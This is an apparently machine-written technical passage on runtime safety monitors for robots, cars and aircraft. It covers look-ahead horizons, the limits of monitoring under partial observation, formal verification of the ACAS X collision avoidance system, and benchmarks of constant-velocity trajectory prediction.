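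For a stationary obstacle, a monitor that projects constant speed needs a horizon of *v*/(2*a*), or 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s. One that simulates the braking needs the full five seconds until the car stops. Fraichard's 2014 report requires the horizon to be at least the decision time plus the time needed to escape. If the car takes half a second to decide, it travels another 15 m, and the constant-speed projection has to reach three seconds ahead.

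No single horizon is long enough for every situation. In the compactor, a robot facing a very wide, very slow plate is far from the exit, so it has to start leaving long before the plate arrives. Predictions also become less reliable further into the future, as researchers have measured in software agents. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that a robot generally can't certify its safety for all future time without strong assumptions about surroundings it hasn't yet perceived. A common solution is to require each approved plan to end in a state where the machine can safely remain, as Black-Box Simplex does.

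### Movement during the check and after it

A cautious designer can drop the constant-velocity assumption and allow for everything another person or vehicle could do. Someone who can run at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 2 m after one second and within 10 m after five. Fraichard pointed out in a 2014 report that this region keeps growing until it fills the whole workspace. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, and the robot has no acceptable move. Replacing the region with probabilities lets the robot move again, but it can then only minimise the risk of collision, without a strict guarantee.

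Fraichard recommends a weaker guarantee called passive safety, under which the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The check then needs to look ahead only until the robot has stopped. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in one second and half a metre. Someone approaching at 2 m/s covers 2 m in that time, so a gap of 2.5 m is enough. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) verifies passive safety for ground robots, assuming that obstacles move continuously and below a known top speed. It also verifies a stronger version, in which the stopped robot leaves others room to avoid it. That version also requires limits on their braking and reaction times.

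Passive safety suits a warehouse robot much better than a car. At 30 m/s, a car takes five seconds and 75 m to stop, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers 150 m in that time. The rule would therefore require a gap of 225 m to every oncoming car, which is impossible on an ordinary two-lane road. Rules for traffic have to assume that other drivers mostly stay in their lanes, even though nothing physically stops them from leaving.

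Margins for other people's movements should at least grow with the look-ahead time. *ColNav* (2026) compares collision checks for a simulated robot. A check with a constant margin of three standard deviations missed 12.2% of collisions. Checks with growing margins missed almost none and had a similar rate of false alarms. The difference was larger when the other objects manoeuvred.

A correct prediction can also become wrong before the machine acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), a robot dodges balls and simulates the consequences of each action in the background. After a ball misses the robot, the next one appears with a random direction. The simulated ball may therefore take a different path from the one that arrives, so the robot can be hit even though the simulation found no collision.

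If objects have a known top speed, a designer can allow for their movement by making the robot sense far enough ahead. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) proves that the sensing range must be at least the relative speed multiplied by the sum of the planning and manoeuvre times, plus a small allowance. With half a second of planning, a manoeuvre of 1.5 seconds and a relative speed of 3.5 m/s, that is 7 m plus the allowance. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) also records the observation time with each prediction its walking robot uses, so that a delay shortens the period the prediction covers. When no valid prediction remains, the robot makes an emergency response instead of assuming the space is empty.

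Someone can replace an entire web page or file between an agent's check and its next action, so the agent cannot protect itself by keeping a safe distance, as a robot can with an obstacle whose top speed is known.

### Two situations that look the same

Suppose a robot arm is about to tilt an opaque bottle over a plate. Tilting the bottle is harmless if it is empty but spills the contents if it is full. A monitor with only a camera receives the same image in both cases, so any rule it follows gives the same answer. It must therefore either allow the spill when the bottle is full or block a harmless action when the bottle is empty.

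Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every monitor in this position. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and add three numbers:

- the chance that the monitor approves the action in the unsafe state;
- the chance that it refuses the action in the safe state;
- the total variation distance between what it observes in the two states, which is 0 if the observations are indistinguishable and 1 if a monitor can always tell them apart.

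If a safe action and an unsafe one produce indistinguishable observations, a monitor must approve both at the same rate. A monitor that approves the unsafe action 5% of the time therefore refuses the safe one 95% of the time, and the two error rates add up to 100%. If the total variation distance between the observation distributions is 0.3, the approval rates can differ by at most 30 percentage points, so the same monitor would still refuse the safe action at least 65% of the time. This limit holds however the monitor reaches its decision, so a larger neural network doesn't help.

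In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) ran the bottle experiment on a real arm, with rice. Before they adjusted the monitor, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% in over half of the action sequences that caused one. They then set the monitor's threshold to allow about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with each bottle, the arm poured from the full bottle 14% of the time and did not pour from the empty one 82% of the time. These rates add up to 0.96, close to the limit of 1 for bottles that look the same. With a touch sensor on the arm's finger, the spill rate stayed at 14%, but the arm did not pour from the empty bottle only 40% of the time. The improvement came from new information that adjusting the camera-only monitor's threshold could not have supplied.

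A monitor can also discard information that its sensors collected. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze containing a movable block. The planner used a world model, a learned model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. In 600 pairs of test scenes, only the block's position differed, which made the same push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter that used the planner's compressed description classified the push the same way in both scenes of every pair, even though the camera images showed the block. A better classifier using that description would not help, because the compression had removed the difference between the scenes. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, classified the push correctly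 in both scenes in 86% of pairs.

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a kind of danger that a monitor doesn't detect at all, as it did here. Mootz and colleagues had set both filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. But when the block caused the danger, the first filter accepted 15.3% of dangerous actions and the second 2.9%. The first filter also refused nearly twice as many safe actions as the second.

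Wan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out safe operation. A designer may be able to prove that the dangerous state never occurs, restrict the machine to actions that are safe in both states, or hand control to a backup. Kim and colleagues' second experiment shows how an action that is safe in both states can help. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained only on camera images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When the team trained the model to predict infrared images too, the filter lifted the pan every time, still using only the camera. It still couldn't tell how hot the wax was, so it lifted the pan early and at widely varying temperatures. This worked because lifting is safe whether the wax is hot or cool.

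A monitor's error rate on single proposals can understate the risk when a planner can retry. Wan and colleagues give the example of a planner that keeps submitting unsafe actions until the monitor approves one. If the monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The increase is smaller if the errors tend to occur together, and it disappears if they always do. They propose that the monitor work out a set of permitted actions before the planner chooses, and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action.

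### Safe steps and failed missions

A journey can become impossible to complete even if every step is safe. For example, a delivery van with 50 km of charge left and 45 km to go can take a 10 km detour without risking a collision, but it will then run out of charge before it arrives.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a driving simulator. A car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They injected faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered the zones or used up the budget, often without causing immediate danger. They tested each monitor on 108 runs.

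| Monitor | Detection rate for mission faults | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Looks ahead, vehicle safety only | 0% | 48% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 41% | 44% |
| Looks ahead, vehicle safety and mission | 59% | 73% |

The zeros are expected, since those monitors had no variables for checkpoints or fuel. The monitor in the fourth row had the right variables and detected many of the faults, but often too late to save the mission, so no more missions succeeded than with no monitor. Looking one or two steps ahead raised the full monitor's success rate to only 52% and 54%, while looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%. Looking eight steps ahead raised it only slightly more in this simulator, to 73%.

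The fallback controller, as well as detection, limited how many runs the full monitor could save. In all 30 runs that the monitor failed to save, the fallback controller had taken over but couldn't complete the mission. It could slow down and follow the lane, but it couldn't plan a new route.

### Six classes of failure

Fraichard's criteria give three of the classes, in which a model leaves out the machine's own dynamics, the way others move, or harm beyond its horizon. A fourth comes from the delay between a decision and its execution, and a fifth from missing or indistinguishable information. These results concern what a single model leaves out, so they don't cover the sixth class, errors that the monitor shares with the controller.

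A wider safety margin can compensate for something the model omits if the omission's effect has a known limit and can be measured in one of the model's variables. For example, extra distance can make up for weak brakes, but a monitor can't leave extra distance around a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

| Failure class | Simplification that causes it | Example | Can a wider margin cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
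| Own dynamics left out | The machine responds at once or always brakes equally well | A check allows 18.75 m for a car that needs 35.6 m on a wet road | Yes, if engineers can bound the error |
| Others reacting or changing course | Others keep their present speed and direction | A pedestrian turns into a robot's path | For short look-ahead times; over longer ones, the margin fills the available space |
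| Change between check and action | The surroundings stay as they were when checked | A hand enters the workspace after the last camera image | For objects with a known top speed, but not for a web page or file |
| Harm beyond the horizon | The check stops after a fixed time or number of steps | A two-second check approves driving at 30 m/s towards a lorry 70 m away | Sometimes; 15 m more is enough for the lorry, but no extra distance prevents a van from running out of charge |
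| Harm in variables the model lacks | The model has too few variables or discards information | A full bottle looks the same as an empty one | Only by treating both as full, which means refusing safe actions |
| Errors shared by monitor and controller | Both rely on the same sensor, data or model | Both miss a pedestrian because their shared camera did not detect one | No |

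## The aircraft collision system compared with a straight-line model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions between airliners. A computer produced the system's decision rules by optimisation, which makes them hard to verify directly. A separate team therefore proved the safety of a much simpler model in which the other aircraft flies in a straight line, and compared ACAS X with that model at hundreds of billions of points.

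### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft, called intruders, and advises the pilot when one may come too close. Its 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", concern only vertical speed. The aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

TCAS, the older system on large airliners, uses hand-written rules and extrapolates the paths of both aircraft as straight lines. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaced those rules with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the estimated probability that an action leads from one situation to another. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an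 advisory carries a small one because it disturbs the pilot.

The computer solves the model backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. It first calculates the penalty for each outcome at that moment. It then moves back one time step, calculates the average penalty for each possible advisory, and keeps the advisory with the lowest. It repeats this until it has covered the whole encounter. Solving an early version took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X only has to look up the stored penalties once a second.

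The version of ACAS X that Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* has two score tables. The smaller table has 698,819 points, one for every combination of 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles. The larger one has 38,053,125 points and covers the vertical side of the encounter, including both aircraft's climb rates and the previous advisory. ACAS X interpolates between the stored points.

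ACAS X accounts for the chance that an intruder will turn or climb. But it minimises an average cost, so a low cost for an advisory doesn't guarantee that following it is safe.

### The straight-line model

Jeannin and colleagues built their model independently of the one behind the tables. It assumes that:

- the sensors measure every position and speed exactly;
- the intruder keeps its speed, direction and rate of climb;
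- the pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed;
- the pilot starts to follow an advisory within 5 s and accelerates at a quarter of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity) or more. For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the figures are 3 s and a third of *g*.

For a climb advisory, the team traced the lowest path a pilot could fly while obeying it. A pilot who obeys the advisory stays on or above this path, so there can be no near collision if the intruder is always more than 100 ft below the path or more than 500 ft to the side. This condition defines a safe region for each advisory. The team used a theorem prover to prove that, in the model, an aircraft never has a near collision if every advisory it follows is inside that advisory's safe region.

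The team wrote the condition in two forms and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, which makes it convenient for proofs but slow to check. The second needs only arithmetic on the present positions and speeds, so the team could check a table entry without simulating any flights. Carrying the safety proof over from the first form to the second originally took more than 200 proof steps. Prebet and Platzer (2026) reduced this to 16 in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*.

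### A climb that the model approves

Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, and needs to gain 100 ft. The pilot takes 5 s to respond, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, or about 8 ft/s². The aircraft reaches 25 ft/s after another 3.1 s, having gained 39 ft, and gains the remaining 61 ft in 2.4 s. The whole manoeuvre takes about 10.6 s from the advisory. If an intruder at the same height is approaching head-on at a closing speed of 800 ft/s, the advisory has to come when the intruder is at least about 8,500 ft away.

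Suppose the intruder starts climbing at 1,500 ft/min just as the pilot responds. During the 3.1 s that the pilot needs to reach that rate, the intruder gains 78 ft and the pilot's aircraft gains 39 ft. Both then climb at the same rate, so the vertical gap stays near 39 ft. If they pass within 500 ft horizontally, this is a near collision, even though the pilot obeyed an advisory that was safe under the straight-line model. The real ACAS X might still prevent it, because it would detect the intruder's climb within about a second and could advise the pilot to descend instead.

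The model makes much more pessimistic assumptions about the pilot than about the intruder. During the response delay, it allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction at a third of *g*. A pilot who did this for the full 5 s would need about 30 s, instead of 10.6 s, to get 100 ft above the starting height. The same check can therefore miss a failure caused by the intruder and raise a false alarm based on an error the pilot would never make.

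### Checking 648 billion situations

The stored values combine into 648,591,384,375 situations. For each one, Jeannin and colleagues compared the advisory from the tables with the safe regions. They counted a situation as a counterexample when the table's advisory failed the check but another advisory would have passed.

With a 3 s response delay, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all situations. They describe the other 97.7% as "safe or unresolvable", so they did not prove all of these safe. A situation is unresolvable if no advisory passes, such as when two aircraft are flying head-on and are already too close to manoeuvre.

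In a longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), the team counted counterexamples and unresolvable situations separately. They checked about 196 billion situations in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot did not need to act. With a 3 s delay and wrong-way acceleration of up to a third of *g*, they found 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable situations. The remaining situations, about 86%, were proved safe under the model's assumptions. This share stayed between 85% and 87% in all 16 combinations of delay and acceleration they tried.

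These percentages are not collision probabilities, because the stored points are closer together where encounters are more dangerous and include extreme cases such as an airliner climbing at 10,000 ft/min.

In one counterexample, the advisory causes the danger. The aircraft are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s, with the intruder 1,200 ft higher. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass after 22 s with the pilot's aircraft about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining 155 ft, and the intruder descends to within 67 ft of the aircraft's height. The team traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the tables, which the developers then began to improve.

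This is good evidence that a crude model can find real faults in a more detailed system. It is weaker evidence that finding them required a proof, because Jeannin and colleagues report that the ACAS X developers had independently found a very similar case by simulation. Some of the other counterexamples are marginal. In one, the aircraft pass 99.84 ft apart vertically, about two inches under the 100 ft threshold for a near collision.

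### Why a mismatch may not be a fault

The first check tests whether an advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. But ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing pilots, then strengthens or reverses it later if the danger grows. Its designers therefore regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. When the team turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, later advisories resolved many of them.

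In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a looser condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Black-Box Simplex similarly accepts a risky command only if a safe plan remains afterwards. Checking both conditions took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. The results below allow wrong-way acceleration of up to a third of *g*.

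| Delay before the pilot responds | Counterexamples if the pilot follows one advisory forever | Counterexamples if a later advisory can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.43 billion | 353 million |
| 1 s | 15.02 billion | 139 million |
| 3 s | 14.95 billion | 278 million |
| 5 s | 15.14 billion | 545 million |

So at least 96% of the original mismatches disappear once the model allows for a correction. Fewer counterexamples don't always mean less danger, because a situation stops being a counterexample once no advisory can resolve it. As the delay increases from 0 s to 3 s, the count in the table's middle column falls by about half a billion, but the number of unresolvable situations rises by more than a billion.

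The remaining counterexamples are more worrying. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 ft apart and closing slowly, at 90 ft/s. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the intruder, 300 ft above it, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes 5 s to respond and can't act on a second advisory until 7 s, no later advisory prevents a near collision. The fastest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 ft/min, which is slower than the intruder's. Advising the pilot to climb at the start would have avoided the problem.

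Even these cases may include false alarms, because the safeable condition guarantees safety in the model, but an advisory that fails it may still be safe. The condition requires a single follow-up that works however the pilot flies in the meantime, while ACAS X selects the follow-up later, based on what the pilot did. The model also assumes that aircraft continue in a straight line, but real aircraft with high vertical speeds are often more likely to level off.

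The comparison can miss failures too. It leaves out sensor errors and the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. It also checks only the stored points. Interpolation between them can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The team therefore calls the comparison a thorough test of the tables but not a verification.

Later work on neural networks has partly covered the states between individual points. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reused the proved ACAS X model to check a collision-avoidance network over continuous ranges of positions and speeds. They proved the network safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and, for the unsafe ones, listed every region that contained counterexamples. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*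 (2020) instead builds the safeable condition into the network, so it cannot issue an advisory that violates the condition.

Both approaches rely on assumptions about how aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) showed that networks inspired by ACAS X were provably safe while the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits, but that relaxing those limits could lead to unsafe encounters.

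### A proof that lets the intruder manoeuvre

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a limit *c*. The proof must include a strategy for the other pilot that prevents a near collision whatever the intruder does. A confused pilot could make the same movements as a hostile one, so this requirement matters even though nobody expects an intruder to try to collide.

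The pilot's strategy is to accelerate at a quarter of *g* plus *c*, so that the aircraft's acceleration relative to the intruder is at least a quarter of *g*, however the intruder accelerates. The advisory's vertical speed is also measured relative to the intruder. The team could therefore keep the original safe-region formula, replacing absolute heights and speeds with relative ones.

In the climb example, suppose the intruder can accelerate at up to a quarter of *g*. The pilot now has to accelerate at half of *g*, twice what the straight-line model required. The aircraft is then 100 ft above the intruder within 5.6 s of the pilot's response, instead of staying 39 ft below it. But if the intruder settles into a climb of 1,500 ft/min, the pilot has to reach 3,000 ft/min, which is more than the 2,500 ft/min maximum that ACAS X can advise.

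The guarantee also requires that the pilot's aircraft can accelerate at least a quarter of *g* harder than the intruder, so it doesn't cover two identical airliners if the intruder may use its full capability. This seems to be the most serious limitation of the result, since airliners often meet others much like themselves. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the two aircraft could agree on a lower cap on the intruder's acceleration, or that one could announce the cap it needs. Either would make the strategy less demanding, but only if the intruder complied.

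A separate version, the game model, lets the intruder change the horizontal closing speed to any value from zero to a stated maximum. An advisory must be safe at every speed in that range. Suppose an intruder at the same height is 5,000 ft away and closing at 500 ft/s. It will be within 500 ft after 9 s, and a pilot who starts climbing at once needs only 5.6 s to gain 100 ft, so the climb counts as safe in the straight-line model. If the intruder could close at 1,000 ft/s, it could be within 500 ft after 4.5 s, when the pilot has gained only 74 ft. The climb therefore counts as unsafe in the game model, which is a false alarm if the intruder never speeds up.

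The extra proof work was a minor drawback of modelling an intruder that manoeuvres. When one advisory has to be safe forever, the proof takes 163 steps for a straight-flying intruder, 196 for one that manoeuvres vertically and 242 for one that manoeuvres horizontally. The proof is much harder when a later advisory can correct the first, and takes 3,402 steps even for a straight-flying intruder. The version with vertical manoeuvres takes only 2,782, because the team had learned from the earlier proof how to organise the cases.

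The model still assumes that the intruder can't turn round and chase the other aircraft, and that the pilot responds to each advisory immediately, without the 5 s delay. The proof that allows corrections doesn't yet cover horizontal manoeuvres. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X tables, so their paper doesn't show how many advisories that passed the straight-line check would still pass against a manoeuvring intruder.

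## Experiments on predicting how people and vehicles move

The model used to check ACAS X assumes that an approaching aircraft holds its course. Many monitors for cars and robots make the same constant-velocity assumption about pedestrians and vehicles. Researchers test this assumption on recordings by giving a prediction method the first few seconds of a real path and measuring how far its prediction is from the rest of the path.

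### Constant velocity against neural networks

The best-known comparison is *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019). It used two sets of video recordings, ETH and UCY, which show 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each method received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity model used only the last two recorded positions. The neural networks trained on four places and predicted paths in the fifth.

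| Method | Average error over the 4.8 s | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (neural network) | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (neural network that takes neighbours into account) | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Constant acceleration | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |
| Basic LSTM (neural network) | 0.99 m | 2.08 m |

Some networks make 20 guesses, and researchers score only the best one. Schöller and colleagues made 20 guesses with a constant-velocity model by randomly varying the direction. Its average error under this scoring was 0.28 m, against 0.32 m for S-GAN, the better of the two networks they compared it with. The scoring is generous because a monitor can't identify the best guess in advance.

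They offered three explanations. One is that the networks had learned how people move in particular places. In the recording called Hotel, most people walk up or down the image, while in the other four most walk across it. A simple network trained on the other four had an average error of 1.59 m on Hotel. The error fell to 0.30 m when they gave the network movements instead of positions and rotated the training paths at random. Another explanation is that a person's earlier movements added almost no information beyond the latest one, so networks that received only the latest step did as well as those that received the full history. The last is that information about neighbours didn't help. Even giving a network the true future paths of the 12 nearest people didn't lower its average error.

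That last finding suggests that avoiding other people rarely changed anyone's path much in these recordings, or that the networks couldn't learn how avoidance changed it. It gives little information about the moments when two people are about to collide.

Newer networks have overtaken constant velocity on these recordings. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a best-of-20 error of 0.20 m for a network called MoFlow and 0.47 m for constant velocity with random variation. Its figure for constant velocity is higher than the 2019 one, so comparisons are only reliable within each paper. The networks lost most of their lead when tested on a dataset they had never seen. With networks trained on every scene except one called Zara2, the average error on the new dataset was 14.5 pixels for the best network, 16.3 for constant velocity with random variation and 17.3 for MoFlow.

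The most accurate method on the new dataset, with an error of 12.2 pixels, was a short program that a language model wrote and improved by trial and error. In one version of the program, half of the 20 guesses continue the person's recent average velocity with some noise. Constant velocity remains a reasonable default for a monitor that has to work in many places its designers have never recorded, because that situation is closer to this second test than to the first.

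### What an average error hides

Schöller and colleagues show one scene in detail, where the worst constant-velocity prediction was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply. They add that nobody could have predicted the turn from the pedestrian's past movement. That is a fair defence of the method as a predictor, but safety monitors are needed largely to handle unexpected movements like this one.

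Suppose that 98 of 100 pedestrians walk straight on and two turn into the road. One model is off by 0.2 m for those who walk straight and by 4 m for those who turn, so its average error is 0.28 m. Another is off by 0.3 m and 1 m respectively, for an average of 0.31 m. The first model has the lower average error, although it is useless for the two pedestrians who turn, who are the only ones in danger.

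An error of 4 m is realistic, because someone who walks along a pavement at 1.4 m/s and turns through a right angle is 4 m from the constant-velocity prediction after two seconds. A monitor that repeats its check ten times a second will correct the prediction soon after the turn, but that may be too late. If the person was one metre from the car's path, they step into it 0.7 seconds after turning. A car travelling at 54 km/h that would reach the same point at that moment is only 10.7 m away when the person turns. It needs 18.75 m to stop even if it brakes at 6 m/s² without delay, so it hits the person at about 35 km/h. At 30 km/h the same car would just stop in time, so constant velocity is a much safer assumption on slow streets.

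Neural networks have the same problem. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), the best network in the first round of tests had an average error of 0.21 m. But in 7,521 cases, its prediction of the pedestrian's final position was off by more than 1 m, which is enough to place someone on the kerb when they are in the road. The average error over the whole path exceeded 1 m in only 247 cases, so counting the paths with a high average error would have missed most of the 7,521.

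Visible signs precede some of the dangerous changes in movement. Styles, Ross and Sanchez (2019), in *Forecasting Pedestrian Trajectory with Machine-Annotated Training Data*, predicted pedestrians' positions in dashcam video up to one second ahead. Their network analyses how the pixels showing a person, including their limbs, have moved over the last nine frames, and uses this to correct a forecast that assumes constant velocity. At one second, the constant-velocity forecast was off by 47.5 pixels on average and the corrected forecast by 34.6. The network did particularly well when someone started to walk, because the constant-velocity forecast assumes that a person standing still will stay there.

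Constant velocity was also a good starting point for the network. When Styles and colleagues had the same network predict the position directly instead of correcting a constant-velocity forecast, its error after one second rose to 54.6 pixels, worse than constant velocity alone.

### Intersections

Drivers at an intersection brake, accelerate and steer almost continuously, so constant speed and heading is a poor assumption there. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (Abdelraouf, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2022) measured how poor the assumption is, using an hour of drone video of 4,871 vehicles passing through a large signalled intersection in Orlando, Florida.

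| Time ahead | Constant velocity | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.18 m | 0.11 m |
| 1 s | 0.48 m | 0.18 m |
| 2 s | 1.54 m | 0.41 m |
| 3 s | 3.16 m | 0.74 m |

Assuming constant velocity gives good enough predictions for half a second, but after three seconds the average error is nearly the width of a traffic lane. The network was trained on the same intersection where it was tested, so its advantage over constant velocity would probably be smaller elsewhere. Abdelraouf and colleagues accept that the constant-velocity assumption holds reasonably well for vehicles following a lane on a motorway.

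The team removed vehicles that were standing still, mostly at red lights, which accounted for about 73% of the recorded positions. Keeping them would have made the average errors much smaller, because constant velocity predicts the position of a stationary vehicle almost perfectly. If its error for those vehicles were zero, including them would cut the three-second average from 3.16 m to about 0.84 m, even though the predictions for moving vehicles would be no better.

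The same paper also tests the common simplification of treating each vehicle as a point at its centre. It uses the network's predictions to count pairs of vehicles that came within two seconds of a predicted collision. There were 126 such pairs when the vehicles had their real outlines and 11 when they were points. With a limit of three seconds, the counts were 240 and 102. Treating vehicles as points therefore missed a larger share of the more urgent conflicts, probably because two cars can touch while their centres are still several metres apart.

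### A driving competition won with constant-velocity forecasts

A prediction matters to a car only through what the car does with it. The 2023 nuPlan challenge tested this in a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Of the 25 teams, the winner was a team whose planner forecast all other road users at constant velocity. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how the driving part of the planner works:

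1. It extends the present velocity of every vehicle and pedestrian eight seconds ahead.
2. It generates 15 possible paths for its own car by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane.
3. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.
4. It follows the path with the highest score, unless it expects a collision on that path within two seconds. In that case it makes an emergency stop.

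This planner scored 92 out of 100 on a set of 1,118 scenarios with reacting traffic, and 86 without any forecasts. A simple car-following rule published in 2000 scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72.

The challenge also rewarded teams for predicting where the human driver had gone, and skill at this had little to do with driving well. The winning team's driving planner scored only 42 on prediction. A small network that ignored all other traffic scored 86 on prediction but 54 on driving. The team won by combining the two approaches and letting a network adjust only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never used.

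The result is good evidence that a simple forecast can support good driving in ordinary traffic. It is weaker evidence that better forecasts would add nothing, because Dauner and colleagues compared constant velocity with no forecast, not with a more accurate one. The simulator also gave every planner perfect information about the positions and speeds of other road users. Constant velocity is still a common baseline for these scenarios, for example in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026).

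### Rarer and more interactive scenes

Some of the same researchers then showed how much the high scores depended on easy scenes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) added obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan recordings to make interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios that include jaywalkers, roadworks, accident sites and lane changes in dense traffic. The winning planner's score fell from 92 to 42, which was still the best of any existing planner they tested. The best learned planners scored 25.

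Constant velocity does not account for the whole drop. The planner cannot change lanes, so it did not reach the goal lane in any of the 30 lane-change scenarios, and it scored zero at accident sites because it stopped and stayed there. In the more relevant jaywalker scenarios, it scored 48, while the older car-following rule scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this to the planner's two-second horizon. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, the planner swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting.

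Adding a language model to choose between manoeuvres such as overtaking and waiting raised the overall score to 53 but left the jaywalker score at 48. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has since used interPlan's tools to build another 80 scenarios, which are dangerous but still allow the car to avoid a crash.

A later experiment isolates the effect of the forecasts better because it changes the predictor while keeping the planner fixed. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) selected 50 nuPlan scenes in which the car's path crossed or merged with another road user's. They used log replay, so other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. One of the two planners they tested considered only the most likely future for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for several possible futures and delayed choosing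 between them.

| Source of the forecasts | Simple planner: score (scenes with a collision) | Contingency planner: score (scenes with a collision) |
|---|---|---|
| Present motion only | 0.70 (18%) | 0.75 (4%) |
| Six neural networks | 0.58–0.70 (10–16%) | 0.79–0.85 (2–8%) |
| The true future | 0.75 (12%) | 0.88 (2%) |

With the simple planner, forecasts from present motion tied for the best score but led to the most collisions, though the difference was small (nine scenes, against six for a planner that knew the true future). Changing the planner made a much bigger difference than changing the predictor. The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every source of forecasts, and only it clearly did better with the networks' forecasts. With forecasts from present motion instead, it drove more slowly and less smoothly, and came closer to other road users. This suggests that a designer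 who keeps a simple planner has little reason to switch to a better predictor.

### Accuracy on recordings and driving performance

Tests on recordings don't capture how other road users react to the car. If a cautious forecast makes the car slow down, the pedestrian in front may speed up, but the recording won't include that response. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for a link between accuracy on recorded data and driving performance by running eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users react.

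They found no significant correlation between a predictor's average error on recorded data and how well the car drove. With the more sophisticated planner, less accurate predictors tended to produce better driving, though the team does not believe this effect is real. Lower error did go with better driving when they measured the error in the simulator, while the car was using the predictions to drive. They estimate that the missing reactions accounted for 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other.

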